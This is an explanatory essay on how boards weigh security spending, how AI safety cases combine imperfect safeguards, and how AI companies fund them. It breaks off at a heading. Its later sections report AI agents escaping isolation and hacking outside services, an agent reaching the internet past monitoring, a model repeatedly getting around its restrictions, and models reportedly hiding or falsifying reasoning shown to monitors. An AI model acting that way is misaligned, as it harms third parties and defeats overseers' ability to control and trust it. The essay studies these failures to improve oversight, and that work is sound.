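NACD's advice assumes that boards decide better when they see risk in dollars. The evidence in *Principle Five* comes from two of NACD's own surveys, in which 43 percent of 158 public company directors and 57 percent of 85 private company directors said that better cyber-risk reporting was very or extremely important. The surveys show that many directors are unhappy with their reports, but not that financial figures would improve their decisions.

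Neither interview study fills this gap, because neither compared boards that received financial figures with boards that didn't. Modi and colleagues searched for metrics and models that could help boards, and narrowed 458 academic and industry papers to 29. They concluded that boards have few meaningful metrics and that most guidance is for technical readers. Opdenbusch and colleagues add that security experts have developed many metrics for managers, but that no research has validated how helpful these are to boards. The case for financial figures is therefore plausible, but their effect on what boards decide has not been demonstrated.

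Modi and colleagues repeat a claim that a survey by the consultancy PwC linked use of the handbook to higher security budgets and better risk management. They got the claim from Larry Clinton of the Internet Security Alliance, which helps produce the handbook. Well-run companies are also more likely to adopt a handbook, which could explain the link. The same problem made a useless control look effective in the earlier example. Higher budgets are a good result only if the companies were spending too little.

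Opdenbusch and colleagues don't count consultancies' studies of boards as sound research, because consultancies have business interests and don't publish their methods or data. This is a little strict, since a consultancy can reach far more directors than a university. But a survey from a firm that sells risk quantification is poor evidence that boards need it.

Numbers can influence leaders, though not always for good reasons. In an earlier study that Opdenbusch and colleagues quote, a CISO said that asking the leadership for staff time to spend on security didn't work, but showing them the results of phishing tests did. The researchers say that CISOs report some figures they know to be worthless because boards demand them. A dollar figure could likewise win approval for the analysts without helping the board see whether the company needs them.

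To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign directors to see the same request in one of three forms. One group would see a heat map, another a separate financial return for each of A, B and C, and a third the cost and remaining loss of every combination. Cutting all three would be the most expensive choice, so if the directors who saw separate returns made it more often than the others, presenting the figures that way would be harmful. The main obstacle is recruitment, since Opdenbusch and colleagues needed about seven months to build trust and gain access to 18 leaders.

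### Presenting a stack to non-experts

Until someone runs such a test, a CISO has to rely on indirect evidence. The experiments favour showing the board combined results, because people combine probabilities badly and react strongly to any mention of failure. The interviews favour a choice that directors can question without technical knowledge. The retailer's request for two analysts could look like this, using the figures from the earlier simulation:

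| | Filter only | Filter and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per year | $0 | $250,000 |
| Average loss per year | $680,000 | $74,000 |
| Chance in a year of an incident above $500,000 | 1 in 4 | About 1 in 30 |
| Yearly saving if every incident cost $100,000 | None | $227,000 before their cost |

The table shows what the company gets for its money, and the last row shows what would make the purchase a mistake. It omits the filter's miss rate and the number of messages it has blocked. The decision depends more on whether an incident at a retailer of this size has ever cost $1 million than on any technical detail. A director who knows nothing about filters can ask whether one has, and who says so.

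Directors may compare the 1 in 30 risk with zero, which no available option offers, and conclude that the analysts are ineffective. The CISO should compare it with the 1 in 4 risk the company faces without the analysts, then ask the board to say explicitly whether it accepts the remaining risk. If the board wants a lower risk, the CISO can return with a price for it.

The committee should get the joint miss rate from someone other than the CISO, who is asking for the money. It could hire an outside tester to plant the test cases. The committee should choose the tester itself and receive the result directly, which makes it harder for anyone to soften the findings. The tester should also have no other business with the company, because some participants in the UK study doubted the independence of auditors who also hope to sell consulting to the board.

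It may also help if someone outside the security team presents the request. At one of the UK companies, the chief financial officer (CFO) takes the CISO's material to the board and brings back the questions. The CISO thought this worked well because the CFO removed the jargon and put security in a wider business context. The drawback is that nobody in the room can answer technical follow-up questions. But briefing the CFO lets the CISO test the explanation before the meeting. If the CFO can't explain why the retailer needs analysts when the filter already catches most abuse, the directors are unlikely to understand it either, and the CISO should rewrite the request.

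## How AI safety cases combine partial safeguards

The retailer's directors can choose between two options by comparing costs and losses. The leaders of an AI company more often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model that could help someone commit a serious crime. Engineers in dangerous industries support such decisions with a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough. A developer that relies on several imperfect safeguards has to explain in its safety case why the combination is safe enough.

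### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "releasing this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Sub-claims divide it into parts that people can check. Evidence, such as a test result, supports the lowest sub-claims. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is good enough and why the sub-claims together establish the top claim. Suppose a filter missed 2 percent of abusive messages in a test. That result supports the sub-claim "the filter stops nearly all abuse" only if somebody can argue that the test messages resembled real ones.

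Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aviation, car making and health care also use them, and British railway operators had to write them from the 1990s. Under this approach, regulators set a goal and leave the operator, who knows the plant best, to show how it meets the goal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI systems, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

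*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm. A control argument is that the model could cause it but safeguards prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause it but won't. The paper's example is an inability argument about cyberattacks, with two sub-claims. The first is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. A developer who can establish both doesn't need safeguards against that harm. Once a model is capable enough to help attackers, the safety case has to rest on the safeguards or on the model's own good behaviour.

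### From test results to a claim about misuse

In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case based on safeguards against misuse. In it, a hypothetical AI developer has testers act as attackers and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would give up when faced with that much effort, and therefore how much harm the safeguards prevent. The case's main claim is that the remaining risk is low.

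This example uses invented numbers to show how the steps fit together. Suppose 100 people a year would try to use an AI assistant for a serious crime, and its help would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the assistant would add an average of one successful crime a year. The developer wants to claim that, with safeguards, it adds fewer than 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years.

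The developer has a filter, and testers need 20 days to find a way past it. The developer's monitoring staff notice an attacker each time he obtains another fifth of what he needs, then close his account and fix the weakness he used. He then needs a day to open a new account and must find another way past the filter, so he has to get past it five times. Half of the remaining attackers give up after every ten days of work.

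| Safeguards | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist | Extra crimes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Monitoring only | 4 | 76 | 0.76 |
| Filter only | 20 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 104 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

Multiplying the separate results would predict that 19 attackers persist against both safeguards. The pair does far better because the monitoring staff make each attacker repeat the work of defeating the filter. Two AI judges that miss the same cases do worse than multiplication predicts, so a developer can't assume that multiplying always underestimates the combined protection.

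The case also shows whether either safeguard could be dropped. Neither comes near the limit of 0.01 alone, so the developer needs both to support its claim. If the limit were 0.3, the filter alone would be enough, and the case wouldn't need the monitoring staff, even though they would still prevent crimes.

Testers can measure how much work an attack takes, but not how patient real attackers are. If 2 of the 100 would never give up, the assistant would add about 0.02 crimes a year with both safeguards running, twice the limit. A filter that only took longer to defeat would not lower that figure. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the evidence about attackers than on the filter's test results, although the developer will probably have far more test results.

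Even the figure of 20 days, or 160 hours at eight hours a day, takes a lot of testing to support. If successes come at a steady rate, testers would have to spend about 480 hours without one before the developer could be 95 percent confident that the average time to a success is at least 160 hours. By the same calculation, the 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 support an average of at least about 330 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute's early progress suggests that a more skilled attacker might need much less.

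The estimate can also become outdated suddenly. If someone publishes a way past the filter, the 20 days no longer apply, and the risk rises to the "monitoring only" level until staff fix the weakness. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep estimating the risk after release, so that they can respond when it rises.

### How doubt accumulates

The invented case depends on at least five claims: that the testers are as skilled as real attackers, that staff notice abuse in time, that about 100 people a year would attempt it, that those people give up at the assumed rate, and that the assistant helps them no more than assumed. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only 77 percent sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If no two claims could be wrong at the same time, the five 5 percent doubts add up, and confidence falls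 to 75 percent. Confidence could be as high as 95 percent if the claims could only be wrong together, because of a single mistake.

Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations, multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts, to a seven-component fragment of the cyberattack case. To be 95 percent confident in the fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3 percent confident in every component. The researchers expect that to be very hard, especially for judgements about the future, and a full case is much longer. With 70 components at 99.3 percent each, multiplying the confidences gives 61 percent confidence, and adding up the doubts gives 51 percent.

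A developer can be more confident that its model is safe when it has separate arguments for safety, any one of which would be enough. Suppose the developer is 80 percent sure that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and 80 percent sure that its safeguards would prevent misuse of that ability. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4 percent, so the developer can be 96 percent confident that at least one is right.

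Two arguments in a safety case may share an assumption, such as that the model doesn't hide its abilities during tests. If the developer is 90 percent sure of that assumption, and each argument merits 80 percent confidence overall, the combined confidence that at least one argument holds is about 89 percent. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't raise it above 90 percent. Safeguards with a common weakness have the same kind of limit, so a measured rate of how often they all miss together is better evidence in a safety case than a separate miss rate for each one.

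A decision maker has to distinguish the risk that a developer claims from its confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. The 95 percent measures how reliable the forecasts are, not how sunny it will be.

Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, but the chance would be 1 in 10 if its argument is wrong. The overall chance is

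0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 0.6 percent. More than four-fifths of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A new safeguard that halves the risk only if the argument is right would lower the total by 8 percent, while one that halves it only if the argument is wrong would lower it by 42 percent. An added safeguard is therefore worth most if it would still work when the developer has misunderstood something important.

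### Judging the argument with Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which numerical confidence is only part of the assessment. Reviewers also check whether the argument is logically sound and complete, because 99 percent confidence in every sub-claim does not justify the top claim if it could be false even when all the sub-claims are true.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the case might be wrong. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so the paper recommends including outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws. The developer can answer a defeater by changing the system or the argument. Doubts that nobody can remove stay in the case as residual risks.

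The paper suggests prioritizing defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence or damage the logic, how likely it is to prove right, and how much work it would take to resolve. A safety lead could use the same criteria to set a budget. In the invented misuse case, a study of how long criminals persist might cost less than a second filter and provide better evidence about whether the top claim is true.

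The probability estimates are harder to defend. Barrett and colleagues propose having AI models simulate a panel of experts to produce them, which would let outsiders repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. But a reproducible estimate may still be wrong, and the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes differed widely from those of its human experts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible estimates are very difficult to get, but that trying is still worthwhile because it leads to better safety cases.

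Aircraft software makers can follow a standard that sets how thorough their safety work must be for a given level of risk. According to the paper, AI developers have no equivalent standard.

### Safe at release or safe throughout

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting most of the method. They say researchers mostly write the case after building the model and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are one step among many. Safety engineers start the case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of service.

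They also find faults in particular arguments. In the cyberattack example, the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They also object to making separate cases for individual steps such as early training, because decisions at one step affect the risks at the others.

This criticism matters for budgets because a safety case written at the end of development gives little credit to early safeguards. If a developer removes dangerous material from its training data, the finished model may do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. A case based only on those tests would attribute the model's safety to inability and might omit the data filtering that caused it. A manager looking for savings could then cut the filtering before the next model.

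The comparison with aircraft engines has limits, because engineers know fairly well which design decisions make an engine safe, while AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do and so depend more on testing. Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case should cover the whole life of a model, but an AI developer that followed their advice would still have much weaker evidence than an engine maker.

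### What developers publish

OpenAI has since moved in the direction they recommend. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

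According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the documentation should explain how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it from other systems, and monitors it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically. The company should also have a plan to pause all affected training when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

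On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes which safeguards the company mainly relies on at each stage. A safety review of both the model and the safeguards comes before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
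|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers use it widely | The model's training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI thinks it can't yet rely on the model's training to prevent harm, so it depends mostly on isolation. In internal use, the model can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code, so isolation gives much less protection. The other safeguards then become more valuable, even if their miss rates stay the same. A finance director who estimated the monitoring team's value during research, when isolation would stop most of what the team might catch, would underestimate its value during internal use.

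OpenAI strengthened its requirements after a failure in July, when a research model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. A smaller failure on 20 September tested the next layer, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours.

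A safety case that relied on monitoring to back up isolation would need separate evidence that the company can detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the model in time. The September failure is good evidence that OpenAI can detect a problem, but poor evidence that it can decide and act in time. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure doesn't include the time staff take to give the order, which may have caused much of the delay in September. OpenAI has also made the stop automatic, with no order needed, when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

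Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's published account of Fable 5's safeguards would supply much of the evidence for a safety case about misuse. To complete such a case, a developer would have to state how much risk is acceptable and explain how the hours testers spent support an estimate of how many additional crimes the model might lead to.

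### Replaying past incidents

A developer can test a new safeguard by replaying old incidents with it in place. OpenAI did this after an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, repeatedly got around restrictions while pursuing its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and let users see more of what it was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, because a series of steps can have a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable.

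OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is more useful to a budget committee than a miss rate from a general test, because it concerns harm that got past existing safeguards. A new safeguard that catches only what the others already catch would catch none of these incidents. But OpenAI gave no counts, and a small set of incidents can't support a strong claim. Even if a new monitor caught all 20 of 20 replayed incidents, its true miss rate for incidents of that kind could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

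OpenAI also designed the new safeguards in response to these incidents, so the safeguards should perform better on them than on new ones. A fairer test would use incidents the designers had never seen. A company can also replay only the incidents it noticed. The escape to Hugging Face's systems happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, while OpenAI's replay recreated situations from everyday internal use, so even a perfect score would have provided little evidence about the risk of that escape.

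OpenAI warns that a model may not attempt the same unwanted action each time an incident is replayed, because of chance and because the recreated situations are imperfect. If the model misbehaves in only half of the replays, counting harmless runs would give a useless safeguard credit for the other half. A developer can deal with this by replaying each incident many times, with and without the safeguard, and counting the unwanted actions the safeguard catches. If the developer has made several changes at once, it also needs to repeat the runs with each one removed to learn which ones it could drop.

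Replays contain only incidents, so they don't measure how much false alarms disrupt users. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. Each adjustment could let more unwanted actions through, so the company would need to repeat the replay after each one before citing the results in a safety case.

OpenAI considers the episode a success for iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system in stages and learns from the problems that appear. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson, who left the company that autumn, objected to strengthening safeguards only once problems emerge. Whether that objection holds depends on how bad the first incident could be. A company can reasonably learn from an unwanted upload, but it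 can't plan to learn from a catastrophe in the same way, so its safety case for catastrophic risks has to rely on evidence from before anything goes wrong.

### Who argues the other side

Developers write their own safety cases, and they usually want to release the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms a developer's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Safety engineers call documents that merely confirm a decision already made "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues agree with Greenblatt that the danger is real. They recommend collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so that the case records what the developer found and isn't written to fit a launch date.

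In a company without a safety case, people still argue for release, but they don't write down their reasons. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. In the hypothetical safety case about misuse, readers can see that the whole argument depends on how soon criminals give up. They wouldn't learn this from a statement that the model has strong safeguards.

OpenAI's September guidelines reportedly require another member of staff to look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report, which the team training the model must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the training is personally responsible for the case, and this counts in performance reviews.

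These rules make it harder to ignore a known problem, but a veto is useful only if a reviewer sees the problem. If three reviewers each had a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of one another, at least one would spot it 88 percent of the time. Reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company are likely to miss the same flaws, so the real figure could be much closer to 50 percent. Whoever writes the dissent report is also an employee, whose colleagues may have spent months preparing the run.

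Outside reviewers are less likely to share the company's assumptions. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the Hugging Face incident. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

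That access still depends on the company's consent. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urge the company to keep its promise to outside auditors and say they fear it may use their dismissal to limit METR's access. Their letter gives one side of the dispute and doesn't show that OpenAI has broken the promise. But an auditor who could lose access at any time has a reason to avoid offending the company, so a board that wants independent advice should settle the terms of access before the review begins.

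A board could also test its reviewers the way it tests a filter. It could ask an outside expert to plant a serious flaw in a practice safety case, such as two safeguards that rely on the same AI model, and count how many reviewers find it.

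## How AI companies fund safeguards and safety cases

AI companies spend money on outside reviewers, replayed incidents and practice safety cases that could otherwise go to training the next model. Writing the safety case is probably the cheapest part, while the computing, testing and delays needed to make its claims true cost much more.

### What safety costs a developer

A rough estimate suggests that running Anthropic's safety filters costs far more than testing them. Anthropic reports that its testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the newer version, which comes to $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on inference, the computing that produces answers for users. If the filters covered all of that traffic, the first version's 23.7 percent overhead would cost about $640 million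 a year, and the newer version's 1 percent overhead about $27 million. The actual running costs are probably lower because not every model needs these filters, and the $340,000 leaves out the work of the engineers who built them.

An effective safeguard can go unused if it is too expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the first version of the filter stopped most attacks, but its computing overhead and wrongful refusals limited how widely it was practical to deploy. Reducing the filter's running cost was therefore safety work, even if a budget would list it under efficiency.

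OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a comparable figure for monitoring models during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Monitoring's share of a whole cluster's computing is smaller, because training uses a lot of computing besides inference and not all inference is monitored. If monitored inference took up half of a cluster, monitoring would add 10 percent to the cluster's work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) misreads the figure as a fifth of a computing cluster given up to police other models.

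Anthropic cut its computing overhead by running a lightweight check on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. OpenAI can't expect the same saving, because its monitoring already works this way. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which have to process whole sequences of actions. These sequences can be much longer than a question and its answer.

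OpenAI told reporters that it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But if a company is short of chips and could use the same ones to serve customers or run monitors, a monitor costs it the income those customers would have brought in. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for its Astra model was straining capacity.

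Filters can also slow a product down if they must approve an answer before the user sees it. Delays to research are much more expensive. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give a sum. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, or about $158 million every two weeks. A developer of that size would waste about that much if all its research computers stood idle for two weeks, and would also lose income from a later release. A partial pause costs less, because the company can use the chips for something else.

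### The safety tax

All these costs are part of what Dung and Mai call the safety tax. They argue that a higher tax makes developers more tempted to proceed without the safety measures. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but developers would give up so much that many would ignore the proposal.

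A cheap safeguard can prevent more harm than a more effective one that few companies will buy. Suppose ten developers face equal amounts of misuse. A filter that stops 95 percent of it, but that only three developers can afford, prevents 28.5 percent of the total. If all ten can afford a filter that stops 60 percent, it prevents 60 percent of the total. The expensive filter prevents even less if determined abusers move to the seven developers without it.

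### How large a share goes to safety

The public can't tell what share of an AI company's money, staff or computing power goes to safety, although Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies.

| Spending ($m) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
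| Computing for inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | Included in "other" | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | 2,900 (30%) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the filings for their January 2026 IPOs. The figures for Anthropic, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative, come from press reports. None of the three breakdowns has a line for safety.

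Adding such a line wouldn't help much, because many expenses serve two purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model safer, but Dung and Mai point out that it also makes the model more useful. A company could change its reported safety share just by counting all of that training as safety or none of it.

Counting published research avoids the accounting problem but creates others. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, the company best known for safety. The essay suggests a harmless explanation for Anthropic's decline, which is that its product teams may have begun to publish more. The count also gives a short announcement the same weight as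 a year's research, and compares blog posts from two companies with papers from the third. Much safety work, such as reviewing accounts and answering alerts, never leads to a publication.

Public promises are even less reliable, as OpenAI's best-known one shows. In July 2023 the company pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, work that a new "superalignment" team would do over four years. Because the amount was fixed, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, the same amount would have been 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

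The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not said how it would measure the 20 percent, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether it was keeping the promise. (The 20 percent in the 2026 monitoring estimate is a different quantity, and it doesn't mean OpenAI has now kept its pledge.)

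### The internal advocate and the CISO

A safety lead who asks for money at an AI company is in much the same position as a CISO. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The people who want to release a model therefore also decide which safeguards must be in place first.

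An AI company's leaders usually understand the technology better than a retailer's directors do, but some claims are hard for anyone to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites company insiders who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. If that is right, a monitoring report that shows no problems may mean that the model behaved well or that it concealed what it did. The CISO has a similar problem after a year without incidents, which could mean that the safeguards worked or that they weren't needed.

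The AI advocate has two further problems. Rivals may not pay for the same safeguards, and most of the harm may fall on outsiders. To illustrate the first problem, suppose a safeguard costs each of two equal developers $10 million a year, and a developer that buys it alone also loses $15 million in sales to the other. If the safeguard prevents $12 million of a developer's own losses, each is $2 million better off when both buy it, but neither gains by going first. A binding agreement between them would solve this first problem.

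If the safeguard instead prevents $6 million of the developer's own losses and $50 million of other people's, each developer would be $4 million worse off under the agreement. Neither has a financial reason to sign, although the public would gain far more than the companies would lose. An advocate who blames only competition may therefore win an agreement on the first kind of safeguard but not on the second.

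AI leaders mostly talk about competition. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow down on their own. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that rival companies might pause together, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly argues that the United States can't pause because China won't.

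This argument is convenient for anyone who would rather not pay, and OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt it. The company paused part of its training that summer although its rivals did not, released Astra on 3 September, and then had more demand than it could serve. Two weeks is a very short test, and a six-month pause could end differently, but the case suggests that a developer can accept a modest delay without serious commercial harm.

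The harm to outsiders is easier to document. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, they hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. A forecast of OpenAI's own losses would include outsiders' losses only to the extent that OpenAI expected to compensate them or lose business.

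OpenAI has asked governments to change these incentives. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and government measures. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, is sceptical of such appeals. Curi and colleagues quote him as saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

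### What the 2026 incidents paid for

After the Hugging Face attack, safeguards that would have been very hard to justify in June got approval within weeks. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In late July it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones continued.

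OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had previously focused on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of its best models and its most advanced reinforcement learning, and had left some other runs with tools unmonitored. The Hugging Face attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of ability.

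A second failure followed on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the system's kill switch failed.

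| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI then did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks, strengthened isolation and monitored more of its research |
| 7 August | OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| 20 September | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced on 23 October that training had resumed without internet access |

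OpenAI continued to spend on safeguards after the second failure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which announced the restart, describes using its strongest models and a lot of computing power to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of strengthened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. In November, the company brought in four outside organizations to check its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI also published its guidelines for safety cases eight days after the September failure.

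### Do arguments ever come first?

The simplest reading of this sequence is that companies fund safeguards in response to incidents rather than arguments. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its August measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

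The dates partly support OpenAI. The 7 August decision followed an assessment of Astra's abilities, not an attack by Astra. In 2025, OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of any model with critical abilities, even one the company had no plans to release. OpenAI had therefore accepted the case for these safeguards more than a year before the Hugging Face attack.

The pause began in late July, before OpenAI reached its decision about Astra. The company may have had early signs by then, but the attack is the more likely cause. Nobody can tell how firmly OpenAI would have applied its rule without the attack, because it made the decision within three weeks of discovering the attack, while its staff were already building the new monitoring system.

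Smaller failures have also led companies to fund safeguards. OpenAI paid for its whole-task monitor only after an internal model had repeatedly got around its restrictions.

Anthropic provides better examples of spending before an incident. It built its filters against chemical and biological weapons without a known weapons attack to justify them, then paid for a second version after finding weaknesses in the first through its own testing. Its block on biology questions at the launch of Fable 5 is another example. Its recent decision to delay a model's early training while it improved security is harder to classify, because eWeek had already reported that Anthropic, too, had disclosed cases of its models accessing real organizations' systems during evaluations.

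The superalignment pledge shows that decision makers can be persuaded to promise resources without then providing them. The pledge seems to differ from Anthropic's filters in whether the company could proceed without funding the work. Anthropic treated adequate safeguards as a condition of releasing its models, so refusing to fund the filters would have delayed a product. No release depended on the superalignment team's work, so OpenAI could leave the team's requests unmet without immediate consequences. OpenAI's research environments apparently had no strong condition of this kind until an incident created one.

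These are only a few cases, and companies rarely publish the arguments that failed. But if the pattern holds, advocates in a year without incidents do better asking for a rule, such as "no training run with tools until monitoring covers it", than for a percentage of the budget.

Another disadvantage of waiting for an incident is that it directs money toward fixing the last failure. OpenAI spent much of August improving isolation, yet the September agent still found a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI also has its own models attack its containment, which is a better use of money because it can find weaknesses that no incident has yet revealed.

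### The dispute over whether companies do enough

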